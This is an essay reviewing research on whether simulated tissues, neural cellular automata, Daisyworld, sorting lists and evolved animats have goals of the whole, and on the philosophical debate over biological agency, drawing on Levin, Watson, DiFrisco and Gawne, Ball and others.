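Late life wasn't under selection in either the striped tissue or the face, so a lack of selection can't by itself explain why they differ. The most important difference is probably that the program kept giving the striped tissue feedback on its errors after step 100. Pio-Lopez and colleagues concluded from the striped tissue that long-term survival doesn't need separate selection. That conclusion holds for a tissue that keeps receiving this feedback, but the face received none.

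The comparison is hard to interpret because the models differ in other ways. The face has to withstand noise in every cell's state. Its eyes are also small patches surrounded by another cell type, while each stripe covers a third of the sheet. Within the face, the large mouth lasted much better than the eyes.

### Did the face lose a goal?

Pio-Lopez and colleagues (2025) propose that development binds cells to a common task, and that once the task is complete and the cells have no new goal, the group gradually becomes a collection of individuals. They compare this with animals that decline when they have nothing to pursue.

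The same study notes that the face's behaviour after step 35 "is not subject to selection", which may be enough to explain the deterioration. Evolution kept networks that formed a face in time, regardless of what they did 600 steps later. Far more patterns lack a proper eye than have one, so an unguided change will probably make the face worse.

Only the researchers' scoring ends at step 35; nothing in the tissue changes. The same network keeps running, and the cells have no information about the score or the time. The face was complete by about step 20, so if finishing the task dissolved the group, we might expect trouble well before step 600. A defender of the theory could answer that the bond weakens slowly, but the theory would then need some quantity in the cells that measures the bond, and the study doesn't identify one.

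A controlled experiment on other neural cellular automata also favours the simpler explanation. Zuo, Shi and Liu (2026), in *Where Does Randomness Matter in Neural Cellular Automata?*, trained 30 of them by gradient descent to draw a flower or a heart. All 30 drew it accurately by step 96. Ten had practised only growing from a single seed. Another ten had also practised on patterns that were already formed, and the last ten on damaged patterns as well. The researchers then let them run for 4,096 steps:

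| Training | Still on target at step 4,096 | Change in the error caused by damage (flower, heart) |
|---|---|---|
| Growing only | 2 of 10 | 46% larger, 46% larger |
| Also on formed patterns | 10 of 10 | 7% larger, 4% smaller |
| Also on damaged patterns | 10 of 10 | 85% smaller, 99% smaller |

Maintaining a pattern and repairing it thus turned out to be separate abilities, and each depended on training. Zuo and colleagues also slightly perturbed the cells at step 96 and measured the effect 64 steps later. In automata trained only to grow a pattern, the effect typically became three or four times as large. In those trained on formed patterns, it shrank to about a fifth or an eighth, so their pattern behaves like an attractor.

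The automata trained on formed patterns completed their task as fully as the others and were given no new one, yet they didn't decay. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that reaching a goal is itself harmful. The two automata that kept the target pattern after being trained only on growth show that decay isn't inevitable without training on formed patterns.

Pio-Lopez and colleagues could reply that practice on formed patterns gives a tissue the goal of maintenance. They attribute ageing partly to "the lack of an evolved regenerative goal", and they suggest comparing their face with a tissue that has learned to regenerate. On this view the two explanations largely agree, but "loss" is the wrong word, because the face never had a goal of maintenance.

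The two explanations would still predict different results for one experiment, in which the cells are given a new and unrelated target, such as adding a hat. This should help preserve the eyes if cells stay together because they have something to work toward, but not if the eyes are lost because nothing ever selected for keeping them.

A tissue can also stay active after its pattern is complete, so a pattern that looks still may be one that the cells are constantly renewing. Masumori and colleagues found that the cells of their self-repairing lizard kept fluctuating long after it had formed, even when every cell updated at every step, which removed chance from the timing. The most active cells changed about a hundred times as much as the average cell. Kvalsund and Stovold (2026), in *Stability and Geometry of Attractors in Neural Cellular Automata*, found regular and nearly regular oscillations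 in a similar picture of a gecko.

Biologists have long explained ageing by weak selection late in life. Few animals in the wild reach old age, so selection does little to remove mutations that cause harm only then, and it can favour a gene that helps animals when young but harms them when old. Pio-Lopez and colleagues list this weakening of selection among the factors their model omits, but the model's fitness function ignores everything after step 35, which is an extreme case of it.

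*Evolution, the mother of age-related diseases* (Fontana, 2025) describes a model in which selection weakens with age. A face grows from one cell and reproduces at step 7, and later steps count for less and less in its fitness. Genes timed to act at step 8 or later are poorly adapted, so the changes they cause mostly spoil the face. Fontana sees these changes as experiments, a few of which evolution can later move to an earlier age. This model has bad instructions specific to old age, whereas the other 2025 face model has only a network that evolved for something else.

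Evidence from real animals doesn't yet favour a lost goal over weak selection as an explanation for ageing. Pio-Lopez and colleagues predict that species that keep growing or regenerating, such as lobsters and planarians, should age very little, and they cite signs that they do. We would expect the same if selection had favoured lifelong regeneration.

Planarians can maintain an organ in a place where they would not form a new one. When a worm loses part of its body, the chemical signals that mark positions along the body shift to fit its shorter length. According to *Positional information specifies the site of organ regeneration and not tissue maintenance*, these signals determine where a new eye will form, but an old eye that is now in the wrong place can persist, competing with correctly placed eyes for new cells.

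## When a goal belongs to the whole

What sustains one part of a body may not suit the whole, as the misplaced planarian eye shows. The simulations raise a similar question about whether their end states are goals of the whole system or only results of what the parts do. The table compares the five cases. The simulated face represents the tissues that repair themselves or age.

| System | End state | Location of the target | Source of the target | Perturbations it survives | Does any part receive a reward for the whole's success? |
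|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daisyworld | Patches at 17.5 °C and 27.5 °C, and a habitable planet | None for the planet; each daisy's growth peaks at 22.5 °C | The modellers, who chose the growth curve | A sun that brightens to about twice its initial strength; over most of that range, the loss of half the daisies | No |
| Sorting list (bubble rule) | Numbers in ascending order | No number contains the finished list; each follows a rule about its neighbours | The programmers | Reshuffling; one movable frozen number | No |
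| Lenia pattern | A compact shape that travels | The update rule, which has the shape as an attractor | A search that rewarded reaching a point, not having a particular shape | Still obstacles, and some moving ones | No |
| Striped tissue | Three coloured stripes | The program, which compares the sheet with the flag at every step | The programmers | The loss of part of the red stripe, but not all of it | Yes, each cell gains energy when its stripe matches the flag |
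| Face | A face with two eyes and a mouth | The evolved network and the cells' starting states | The programmers, through the fitness function | Ordinary noise for several hundred steps | No |

Selection scored the whole face, and the Lenia search scored whole patterns. But during a run, only the striped tissue's cells receive something that depends on how closely a larger structure matches a target.

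### From the cell's goals to the body's

Levin argues that the goals of bodies grew out of homeostasis in single cells. A cell on its own keeps quantities such as its energy within a range and responds only to nearby events. When cells join into a network, they can respond to more distant events and correct larger deviations. In Levin's theory, they then regulate the shape of an organ much as each cell regulates its own chemistry.

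Levin's main example of how cells join is the gap junction, a channel between neighbouring cells. A chemical that reaches the outside of a cell has clearly come from elsewhere. But when an injury raises the calcium level in one cell and some of that calcium passes through a gap junction, nothing shows the next cell that the calcium came from a neighbour, so it reacts as if it had been injured itself. Cells joined this way can't keep their histories apart, so they respond to one another's problems as they would to their own.

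The theory also says that this process can reverse. In cancer, gap junctions close, and in Levin's account the cells return to the goals of single cells, multiplying and migrating as if the rest of the body were just their surroundings. Levin cites experiments in which changing the electrical connections between cells caused melanoma without any mutation, or suppressed tumours despite strong cancer-causing mutations. These results show that the connections influence cancer, but not that they maintain a goal of the body, since they might simply carry signals that restrain growth.

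Some of Levin's other examples are more relevant. A newt's kidney tubule is normally 8 to 10 cells around. If experimenters enlarge the cells, fewer make up the tubule, and if the cells are enormous, a single one bends around to enclose a normal channel. The end state is the same although the parts reach it differently. In planarians, experimenters can briefly alter the voltage pattern across the tissue and produce a two-headed worm. If they later cut that worm up without further treatment, the pieces grow two heads again, although the genes haven't changed. Levin takes this to mean that the tissue stores a target that experimenters can rewrite, like the setting on a thermostat. It could also mean that the tissue has two attractors, as Daisyworld does under a bright sun, and that the treatment moved it from one to the other.

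Levin compares agents by the size, in space and time, of the largest goals they can pursue. A bacterium follows nearby gradients from moment to moment. A dog can plan further ahead but can't care about what will happen in the next town in two weeks. People can work for causes that will outlast them. In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) call the range of an agent's goals its cognitive light cone, and define it as the region of space and time in which events can prompt the agent to take corrective action.

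This measure is hard to apply to the simulations because it can rank systems only after someone has decided what their goals are. If Daisyworld's goal is to keep a planet habitable, it has a much larger goal than a sheet of 81 cells does. But Levin means goals that a system can represent, and nothing in Daisyworld represents the planet's temperature.

### Navigating and remapping

*Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization* (Hartl, Pio-Lopez and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer version of the theory, in which a goal is a target position in a space of possible states. The space might contain all the shapes a body could have, or all its possible patterns of gene activity. A system is competent to the extent that it can start from different positions and reduce its distance to the target until it gets there. The larger system also changes the landscape for its parts,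 so that each part can follow the local slope and still end up somewhere that suits the whole.

The 2026 version adds a second ability, remapping, or updating an internal representation of the space through experience. For example, an animal's brain forms a new map in unfamiliar surroundings. Hartl and colleagues also apply the idea to planarians that lose their heads in water containing barium and then grow new heads that tolerate it, although wild planarians never encounter barium. They describe the worm's cells as searching the space of gene activity for a state that works. This description is reasonable, but it doesn't explain how the cells find the right genes among tens of thousands.

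A list under the bubble rule navigates in this sense, since each swap brings it one step closer to sorted order. It doesn't remap, because its rule never changes. The selection rule comes a little closer to remapping because it updates each number's stored target, but outdated targets can also leave a rearranged list stuck.

Hartl and colleagues count neural cellular automata among the systems that both navigate and remap. However, the networks in the striped tissue and the face stay fixed during a run, so any remapping would have happened while the networks were evolving.

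### Conflicts between the parts

Reducing an error doesn't by itself show that a whole can do more than its parts, since a marble rolling downhill also reduces its distance from the bottom. In *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, Richard Watson (2023) proposes treating whatever the parts normally do as their goals, then asking whether they do it better because of how they are organized.

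Parts often get in each other's way, and they can all get stuck if each follows its own immediate interest. Watson holds that a whole has competence of its own if it resolves such conflicts by accepting a short-term loss that leads to a larger gain. The relations that make this possible should come from the system's own experience, without anyone rewarding the system as a whole. Watson treats this competence as a matter of degree. Even a ball with momentum scores slightly above zero, because its past motion can carry it over a small bump into a deeper valley.

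A small example, which isn't Watson's, shows how this works. Ann and Bob are a couple, and so are Cat and Dan. The four of them choose between two cafés. A couple in the same café earns 3 points, and any other two people in the same café earn 1. If the couples are in different cafés, the total is 6. If Cat joined Ann and Bob, the move would lose 3 points and gain 2, so Cat stays. The others stay for the same reason, even though all four together would earn 10.

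Now suppose Cat comes to value Ann's and Bob's company twice as much. Cat moves, because 4 is more than 3. By the original scoring, the total drops from 6 to 5, then rises to 10 when Dan follows. The group gets past the obstacle because a relation between its members changed.

Watson describes a network in which such changes happen without a teacher. Random shocks repeatedly disturb the network, and after each one it settles into a stable arrangement. Meanwhile, each connection changes slightly to reinforce whatever combination of states its two units tend to be in. The arrangements that the network reaches most often therefore become even easier to reach. This helps because the network tends to reach better arrangements from more starting states. Watson reports similar results for a simulated ecosystem in which selection acted only on individuals.

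The café example is an exception to that tendency. If the four start in random places and move one at a time in random order, whenever moving would benefit them, they all end up together only half the time. The couples always end up together, so their ties grow stronger. Ann and Cat end up together as often as apart, so on average their tie doesn't change. The group would keep getting stuck as often as before.

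Watson emphasizes experience partly because a reward leaves much of a system's behaviour undecided. In one example, a small network has to report whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Two networks with different internal arrangements get all four training cases right but disagree on half of the full range of possible inputs. The training can't explain that difference, so Watson attributes it to the history of the network as a whole. By the same reasoning, the striped tissue's repairs are more its own than the stripes are, because selection never scored repair. But selection never scored the face's loss of its eyes either, so a behaviour can evidently be a system's own without being one of its goals.

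### Applying Watson's criterion

All five systems are candidates for having a goal of the whole by Levin's standard, since each reaches an end state larger than any of its parts, but none fully meets Watson's standard.

Daisyworld does well on the basic comparison. Black and white daisies together survive over more than twice the range of sunlight that ground-coloured daisies can, and nothing rewards the planet for this. But the daisies never take a loss for a later gain, and each colour's effect on the temperature is built into the model rather than acquired.

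Watson's criterion gives some support to Zhang and colleagues' claim that sorting lists delay gratification. The criterion concerns conflicts between parts, so it can apply even if sortedness is a poor measure of distance from the goal. Under the bubble rule, each number's moves depend only on its neighbours. When 2 4 1 3 becomes 2 1 4 3, the count of neighbouring pairs in conflict rises from one to two before it falls to zero. However, the list does not learn from sorting itself, even repeatedly.

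The striped tissue is almost the reverse of Daisyworld. Its cells stay alive by forming stripes together, and in the long runs the tissue sometimes moved away from a nearly correct flag before returning to it. But the energy supply and the fitness function provided plenty of the system-level reward that Watson wants to exclude.

The criterion is harder to apply to Lenia patterns and the face, because their cells have no obvious goals. As Watson says, we could choose the parts' goals arbitrarily and still measure how well the whole serves them, but the answer would depend on our choice.

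### Shared stress

Levin proposes that sharing stress is one way cells come to act as a unit. Shreesha and Levin tested this in their simulation of a smiling face. Each embryo starts as a scrambled version of the target face, and misplaced cells are stressed and may share their stress with the cells that block them. When an unstressed cell detects a stressed neighbour, it sends a signal that fades with distance. Stressed cells of the opposite colour move toward the strongest signal by swapping places with cells along the way.

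In each generation, the 10% of embryos closest to the target after development reproduced, with a few random swaps as mutations. The population that shared stress formed a perfect face after about 100 generations on a 20-by-20 grid and about 400 on the 30-by-30 grid. The population whose cells moved without sharing stress had not formed one after 1,000 generations, even on the smaller grid.

Embryos whose cells could move but didn't share stress eventually did worse than embryos whose cells couldn't move. On the 30-by-30 grid, embryos that didn't share stress made only about 100 swaps before their cells got stuck, while those that shared it made about 4,500. Those 100 swaps helped early on, but the embryos' inherited starting arrangements improved very little. The embryos whose cells couldn't move had to improve their starting arrangements, and in time they overtook those that moved without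 sharing stress.

Shared stress is supposed to make a cell that is already in the right place move to help a misplaced one. In the simulation, it instead opens a temporary tunnel through the correctly placed cell, which stays where it is. This removes the conflict, so no correctly placed cell has to give anything up. The result shows how useful it is for cells to get past one another, but it doesn't show the kind of sacrifice that Watson describes.

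Shreesha and Levin also tried to measure the cognitive light cone. In one embryo with stress sharing and one without, they recorded the greatest distance at which a moving cell displaced another. This distance fell from 30 cells at the first step to zero by step 85 with sharing, and from 5 cells to zero by step 10 without. But it measures influence rather than the size of a goal. Something can have distant effects without having a large goal, as when a snowball starts an avalanche.

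They also tested whether an observer could work out the target from a map of the stress. During development, the map's similarity to the target rose from about 0.53 to 0.61 for a thumbs-up, but fell from about 0.47 to 0.25 for the smiling face. They conclude that the embryo's goal is largely hidden from outsiders, a simple form of the privacy of minds. However, it is hidden only because the observer has nothing but the stress map. Each cell has one of two colours and is stressed when it has the wrong one, so anyone who knew each cell's colour and its own stress before sharing could recover the whole target by reversing the colours of the stressed cells.

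### Cells that correct errors

*Evolutionary Implications of Self-Assembling Cybernetic Materials with Collective Problem-Solving Intelligence* (Hartl, Risi and Levin, 2024) examined how evolution changes when cells can correct errors. The target was a Czech flag on an 8-by-8 grid. The genome contained a starting state for each cell and the weights of a small network that all the cells used. Development lasted 25 steps, with random noise in every cell. Selection scored the whole flag with a formula like the one for the ageing face and did not reward individual cells. For comparison, the researchers ran the same task with the cells' actions switched off, so evolution could improve only the starting states.

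In two example runs, evolution solved the task in 428 generations when the cells could act and in 668 when they couldn't. The score climbed steadily as the starting states improved in the run without action, but in the run with action it jumped whenever a useful change to the network appeared, and the starting states alone still formed a poor flag.

The researchers then varied the noise and the probability that a cell carries out the action its network proposes. Without noise, evolution was fastest when cells hardly acted. At the two highest noise levels, evolution never solved the task within 2,000 generations if the cells couldn't act. At moderate and high noise, it was fastest when cells carried out half of their proposed actions. Hartl and colleagues suspect that cells with poorly evolved networks spoil good starting arrangements if they act too often.

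In another experiment, this probability could evolve too. With little or no noise, most populations evolved to stop acting altogether, while under heavy noise most evolved a probability close to the maximum. The study's summary says that evolution is much faster when cells are competent, but this is true only if there is enough noise for them to correct.

These results give a practical reason for evolution to favour cells that correct errors. They are weaker evidence that the goals of cells grow into the goals of bodies, because these cells began with no goals of their own and selection was for the flag from the first generation.

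### Where the system ends

To say that a goal belongs to the whole, we have to know what the whole includes. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, argues that observers bring goals into existence by choosing where to draw a system's boundary. A goal-directed system gets from many starting states to a few end states, so we can't tell from the end state where it started. But the basic laws of physics are reversible, so information about the start can't disappear. It must have moved to something the observer left out of the system.

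Samengo's example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that guards a door between two chambers of gas and lets molecules through only from right to left. All the gas ends up on the left, wherever each molecule began, so the gas seems to have a goal of shrinking. Meanwhile, the demon's memory fills with records of where the molecules were. Suppose there are 100 molecules and we record only which chamber each is in. They could have started in any of 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements and they finish in one, so the gas has lost 100 bits of information and the demon has gained them. If we count the demon as part of the system, no information has been lost, and by Samengo's reasoning there is no goal.

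The same argument applies to a list being sorted. A hundred different numbers can start in about 10¹⁵⁸ orders but finish in only one. If the computer recorded every swap, someone could use the record to restore the original order. The list would still have a goal, but the list and the record together would not.

Observers can't draw just any boundary and find a goal inside it, though. The gas does end up in the left chamber, and it wouldn't if the demon left the door open. Samengo partly accepts this, and adds that observers attribute goals only where doing so gives good predictions with little effort. Levin and Resnik also hold that detecting an agent depends on the observer, but they say observers can be wrong. If they can, something besides the observer's choice must determine whether an agent is present. *Biological agency* is more skeptical of the language of goals and agency than any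 of them, and calls the case for treating organisms as agents theoretically unsound.

Whether the striped tissue has its own goal depends on where we draw the system's boundary. If the system is only the sheet of cells, its target comes from outside. If it also includes the program that measures the stripes and feeds the cells, it has all five parts of a feedback system, and we can reasonably say its goal is to form a flag. The larger boundary seems better for explaining the stripes, because changing the flag stored in the program would change what the cells receive.

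### Two animats with the same score

One way to avoid relying on an observer is to look for boundaries in a system's own causes and effects. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) does this with simulated creatures that evolved to catch falling blocks one unit wide and avoid blocks three units wide. Unlike the daisies and the sorting lists, these animats have a small artificial brain, a network of on-off logic gates with two sensors, two motors and up to four elements in between. After 60,000 generations, 13 of 50 populations had produced animats with perfect scores, and six of those 13 had evolved feedback connections.

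Albantakis compares two of the perfect animats, each with two inner elements. In one, signals pass only forward, from the sensors through the inner elements to the motors. In the other, the inner elements also affect each other. The comparison uses integrated information (Φ), which measures how much of a system's causal structure would be lost by cutting the system at its weakest point. When signals only pass forward, there is always some part that the rest doesn't affect, so Φ is zero. For the two inner elements that affect each other, Φ is above zero. Albantakis regards them as a unit with a boundary of its own, whereas any boundary inside the first animat would be arbitrary.

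Both of these animats handle every block correctly, so no test of performance could tell them apart. Albantakis concludes that whether a goal means anything to a system depends on what the system is, not on what it does. Integration may still have practical advantages. In a harder task, with two block sizes to catch and two to avoid, the animats evolved more integrated networks. A forward-only network could in principle do the same task but might need many more elements.

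A system can have a boundary without having a goal, and Albantakis doesn't claim that the integrated animat has a goal. Its boundary is also awkward because it leaves out the sensors and motors, and the two elements inside it can't detect or catch a block without them. The whole animat can do both, but it isn't a unit by this measure.

A similar problem could arise with a moving pattern in Lenia. The pattern's cells affect one another and the dark cells just ahead, which soon become part of the pattern. A boundary based on cause and effect might therefore enclose much more of the grid than the shape we see moving.

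## Are these goals real or only a way of describing?

Two people could agree on where a system ends and on everything it does, yet disagree about whether it has a goal or only behaves as if it had one. Biologists and philosophers debate this question about living things, usually under the name of agency. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) reports that some biologists think all life has agency, while others reject the term for anything except humans.

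James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne made the sceptical case in *Biological agency*, which the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology* published in 2025. They were responding to researchers who say that every organism, with or without a nervous system, can pursue goals and determine its own activity. Their argument about goals has four premises:

1. Organisms tend toward some outcomes and away from others.
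2. In an organism without a mind, this tendency is an adaptation, and natural selection explains it.
3. A goal in the psychological sense requires a mental representation, which only some animals with complex nervous systems have.
4. There is no other kind of goal-directedness.

If all four premises are true, agency has nothing left to explain in a yeast cell or a fern, because mechanisms explain how the organism works and selection explains why it works well. Nobody in the dispute denies the premise that organisms tend toward certain outcomes, but critics have challenged each of the other three.

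### Is a goal without a mind just an adaptation?

An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped organisms survive or reproduce. DiFrisco and Gawne argue that without selection we have no testable way to say what a behaviour is for. Males of the small marsupial *Antechinus* mate so frantically that they become anaemic and die soon after the breeding season, while males isolated by researchers live longer. Their mating looks self-destructive, and only a count of offspring can show whether it is adaptive. Some insects lay their eggs on car bonnets, apparently mistaking them for water. Selection explains this mistake too, because the cues that now mislead the insects used to be reliable.

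Philip Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, calls the premise a category error. Evolution gave organisms goals, just as it gave them eyes, but nobody would explain vision by selection alone, without optics. Likewise, he argues, the fact that hunger is adaptive doesn't explain how a brain produces it or what an animal does about it. Nor can we predict from selection whether a particular fox will chase a particular hare, since the fox may be tired or busy with its young.

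Ball is right that a trait's history doesn't explain how the trait works, but DiFrisco and Gawne never said it did. They leave that explanation to mechanisms, which include optics. Ball also accepts that agency arises from mechanisms, and he compares agency to melting. Physicists find it useful to say that ice melts, even though melting is only heat overwhelming the bonds between water molecules.

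The two sides disagree less than they seem to. They still disagree about whether one general theory could cover how foxes, hares and single cells set their goals and choose between them. Physicists have a theory of melting, but nothing like a proper theory of agency exists yet, according to Quanta Magazine.

### Does a goal need a mental representation?

Ball says that reserving agency for creatures that deliberate is an arbitrary prohibition. He quotes Levin and Dennett, who wrote in 2020 that an agent needn't be conscious or have a mind, and only has to be built so that it can use information to perform tasks, beginning with keeping itself alive.

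The biologist Sonia Sultan, whose work with Armin Moczek and Denis Walsh is one of the critique's main targets, similarly told Quanta Magazine that there was "nothing supra-materialistic or otherwise spooky" in their view. By agency they mean the physical results of natural processes, without conscious desire or intention.

DiFrisco and Gawne suspect that the word brings in psychology anyway, because people see intentions so easily. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving, and most viewers described a story, such as the big triangle chasing the small one. In more recent experiments, people who reject a statement like "the Earth has an ozone layer in order to protect it from UV light" when given time to think are more likely to accept it when given only about three seconds. DiFrisco and Gawne admit that this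 bias doesn't prove any particular attribution wrong.

Ball replies that the viewers of the film were wrong only about where the agency was. Heider and Simmel designed the movements to suggest a chase, so the purpose behind them was the film-makers', not the triangle's.

This is a good reply, but it also weakens the case for goals in some of the simulations. The stripes in the evolved tissue look purposeful, and a person chose that outcome in advance too. Ball's own examples show how easy it is to attribute goals wrongly. He treats a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, as pursuing its prey the way a fox pursues a hare, but phages can't propel themselves and drift until they bump into a bacterium.

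### Can a system have a little agency?

Levin treats agency as a matter of degree, from very simple systems up to people. This seems to fit how evolution works, since it would be odd if one generation had no goals and the next one did.

DiFrisco and Gawne answer with an analogy to flight, which also evolved gradually. They argue that it isn't useful to say the wingless ancestors of birds could fly "to a lesser degree", because this describes the ancestors in terms of what their descendants could do without explaining how the descendants came to do it. They add that people have used the same idea of lesser degrees to argue that elementary particles are slightly conscious.

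Ball concedes part of this, saying it wouldn't help to call the earliest single-celled organisms multicellular "in groups of 1". But he argues that agency is different, because many definitions of it don't mention deliberation, and a bacterium can meet those definitions fully. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that agency isn't all-or-none and that fixed criteria for it are unhelpful.

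Whether the analogy with flight works depends on what degrees of goal-directedness measure. Tugby explains that for Nagel, a system is more goal-directed if it can compensate for a wider range of changes. Suppose a room loses 80 watts for every degree it is warmer than the air outside. A 2-kilowatt heater can then keep it at 20 °C until the outside temperature drops to −5 °C, and a 4-kilowatt heater can do so down to −30 °C. On Nagel's scale, the thermostat with the bigger heater is more goal-directed. This difference in degree is real, and the analogy is no objection to it.

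Giving a thermostat a bigger heater doesn't bring it any closer to having intentions. The analogy counts against using a single scale from thermostats to people, unless someone can show how moving along it produces the abilities people have.

### Is anything left for agency to explain?

In 2022, Sultan, Moczek and Walsh defined agency as a living system's capacity to take part in its own persistence, maintenance and function by regulating itself in response to conditions. Quanta Magazine reports that they think agency can fill gaps in gene-centred explanations, including how new traits originate. For example, if some animals start eating a new plant, this can change which traits selection favours in their descendants, although no gene made them try it.

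DiFrisco and Gawne agree that genes aren't enough to explain development, but they think the solution is to include more of the mechanism in the explanation. What a stem cell turns into depends partly on signals from the tissue around it, and biologists include those signals in the explanation. A whole can also influence its parts without any agency. For example, the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane opens and closes channels in the membrane, and the channels change the voltage. An experimenter also can't show that an organism "as a whole" controls something, because there is no way to disturb the whole organism without disturbing its parts.

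They also call goal-based explanations circular. Suppose someone says that a wound heals because the organism has the goal of healing it. If the only evidence for the goal is that the wound heals, the explanation just repeats what it was supposed to explain. It also can't predict when healing will go wrong, as it does in a tumour. Quanta Magazine notes that Sultan and colleagues deny using the idea this way.

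Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, offers a way to avoid the circularity. If we say that a bacterium swims toward glucose in order to get it, we are also claiming something about what it would have done if the glucose had been somewhere else. An experimenter can test that claim by moving the glucose.

Inferring a system's goal from its behaviour isn't circular if an experiment can show that the inference is wrong. Suppose someone watches a thermostat return a room to 20 °C after a window has been open, and concludes that its goal is 20 °C. If so, the room should also return to 20 °C after a crowd has warmed it to 24 °C. But if the thermostat controls only a heater, the room will stay warm while the crowd is there, and the observer will have to revise the goal to something like "at least 20 °C".

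Fulda also holds that causes alone can't explain why another pathway would have taken over if one of the bacterium's pathways had failed. This is less convincing, because a complete description of the mechanism would include the second pathway. But Fulda's example does show that researchers can discover the pattern before they discover the pathways.

### Levin's test of prediction and control

Levin wants to settle such questions by experiment. In his framework, the degree of agency attributed to a system depends on which description best allows people to predict and control it. Describing a thermostat as having a set point is useful because a person can change what it does by turning the dial, whereas a mechanic has to alter a clock's parts to change what it does.

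To pass this test, a goal-based description has to do better than the best available description without goals. Levin's two-headed flatworms are probably the best candidate, because thinking of the body plan as a stored target that could be rewritten suggested where to intervene.

However, DiFrisco and Gawne offer a rival description, multistability, which means having more than one stable state, or attractor. The gut bacterium *E. coli* prefers to digest glucose and switches to lactose when glucose is scarce. We can call this a decision, but biologists can also model it as a move between two stable states, and that model makes detailed predictions. Multistability would explain equally well why a two-headed worm stays two-headed. One way to tell the descriptions apart would be to see how many different body plans experimenters can write into a worm. A large number would suggest an adjustable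 goal rather than a switch between two stable states.

The headless flatworms are weaker evidence. Pio-Lopez and colleagues studied the worms because they had seen late remodelling in their simulated tissue, and they could have described that remodelling without mentioning goals.

In other cases, explanations without goals work better. Differences in speed explain the clusters in the sorting lists better than a hidden goal does. The simulated face's decay is probably better explained by a lack of selection for maintenance than by the loss of a goal.

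None of this directly compares the two kinds of description. To compare them, researchers could give two teams the same unfamiliar simulated tissue and ask them to restore a damaged pattern with as few interventions as possible. One team would get a description of the tissue's target, and the other a description of how its cells respond to their neighbours.

### When goal explanations help

In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* (*BioScience*, 2026), Bourrat and Barron distinguish whether a system is a candidate for having a goal from whether mentioning goals helps to explain something. People often treat these as one question.

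To decide whether something is a candidate for having goals, Bourrat and Barron imagine moving it elsewhere in its normal surroundings. If it can maintain itself and reproduce there for a while, it is a candidate. A honeybee colony passes, since beekeepers can move hives. A single human gene fails because it can't be copied without the cell's machinery, and most organs fail too. Bourrat and Barron admit that the choice of "normal surroundings" is partly arbitrary, and they say that being a candidate doesn't settle whether something really has a goal.

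A goal explanation can be useful even for something that isn't a candidate for having goals. A full mechanical account of the heart would fill a book, and it is often enough to say that the heart is for pumping blood. Such shorthand can also suggest what to investigate next.

Using goals as shorthand risks leaving things out. Biologists once believed that worker bees existed to serve the queen, which hid how much the workers collectively control her. Bourrat and Barron think that an irrational fear of attributing goals is a mistake, but that seeing them everywhere is at least as bad.

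This is a sensible middle position, though the requirement to reproduce is odd. A mule can't reproduce, but it would be strange to call a hungry mule a poor candidate for having goals. A system's ability to maintain itself seems to matter more.

### Goals as real powers

Unlike the sceptics, Tugby argues in *Teleology* that goal-directedness is a real property that we can't reduce to anything else. Tugby's argument starts with a homing missile that misses. The missile was still aiming at its target, so its goal can't consist in what it achieves. We could instead define the goal as what the missile would have done in other circumstances, but something about the missile must make it true that it would have done those things. If that something is the goal itself, the definition is circular.

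Tugby's solution is that things have powers, which are directed at an outcome whether or not the outcome ever happens. A sugar lump has the power to dissolve even if it never gets wet. An electron's charge is a power too, but on this proposal only the powers of organized systems that are plastic and persistent count as goals. A thermostat that nobody switches on can therefore have a goal, and Tugby thinks even the water cycle might.

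This view accounts neatly for failed goals, but it treats the directedness of a power as basic, meaning that nothing further explains it. Philosophers who believe in powers and those who don't would predict the same flight for the missile, and they would have to run the same tests to find out which goal it has.

### Goals made of something else

Fulda looks for an account that fits goals into the physical world without making them redundant. It would have to show what physical causes produce agency and that goals explain something those causes don't. He compares two accounts and finds that each meets only one of these requirements.

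The organisational account of Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio is a version of the self-maintenance test, in which an organism's goal is to keep its own organisation going. This account shows where goals fit among physical causes, but it ties them too closely to survival. An animal that tries to catch an insect and misses has failed to reach a goal, but it usually survives.

In Walsh's ecological account, a goal is a state that a system reliably reaches by drawing on a range of possible responses to the opportunities and obstacles around it. This definition covers the missed insect, but it doesn't specify what happens inside the system or sharply distinguish agents from other things.

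Fulda proposes to combine the ecological and organisational accounts, using viscosity as a model. Physicists define viscosity by how a fluid flows, so the same definition applies to honey and water, though they are made of different molecules. Physicists can then ask separately which molecular forces produce it. In the same way, the ecological account would define agency, and the organisational account would describe what produces it in a cell.

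Fulda's comparison of agency to viscosity is helpful, but no one can yet measure agency the way laboratories measure viscosity. Viscosity has a unit, and two laboratories that measure the same honey should get about the same number. Mitchell's colleague Henry Potter told Quanta Magazine that measuring different dimensions of agency would be the main way to turn it into a scientific concept. Until someone can do that, a sceptic can accept everything Fulda says about viscosity and still reject agency.

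*What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?* (Cuciniello, 2026) discusses another difficulty for the organisational account, raised by the philosopher Thomas Teufel. On this account, an organism is both the cause and the effect of itself, but its parts keep changing. If this morning's cell and tonight's cell are strictly the same thing, the cell causes itself, which seems impossible. If they are different things, the earlier one has caused the later one, as in any ordinary mechanism.

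Cuciniello concludes that the account succeeds for an organism that maintains a stable organisation but works less well for development, in which the organisation itself changes. This seriously limits its use for a tissue that turns from a blue sheet into a flag.

### Daisyworld and the striped tissue

Daisyworld regulates its temperature although it did not arise by selection among planets. The striped tissue did go through selection, but programmers wrote the score used to select it. The table applies the main tests in this dispute to both. Most of the answers are inferences from the general claims of each position.

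| What a goal requires | Does Daisyworld have one? | Does the striped tissue have one? |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection or a mental representation | No | Yes, if the programmers' score counts as selection |
| Self-regulation that helps the system to persist | Yes, unless only living systems qualify | Yes, while the program rewards stripes |
| Better prediction and control | Yes, for the temperature of the patches | Yes, if the description includes the program |
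| A plastic and persistent power | Yes, over a range of brightness | Yes for the tissue and program together; unknown for the tissue alone |
| Parts that produce and maintain one another | Partly, because the daisies and the climate sustain each other | Only weakly, because the program decides what keeps a cell alive |
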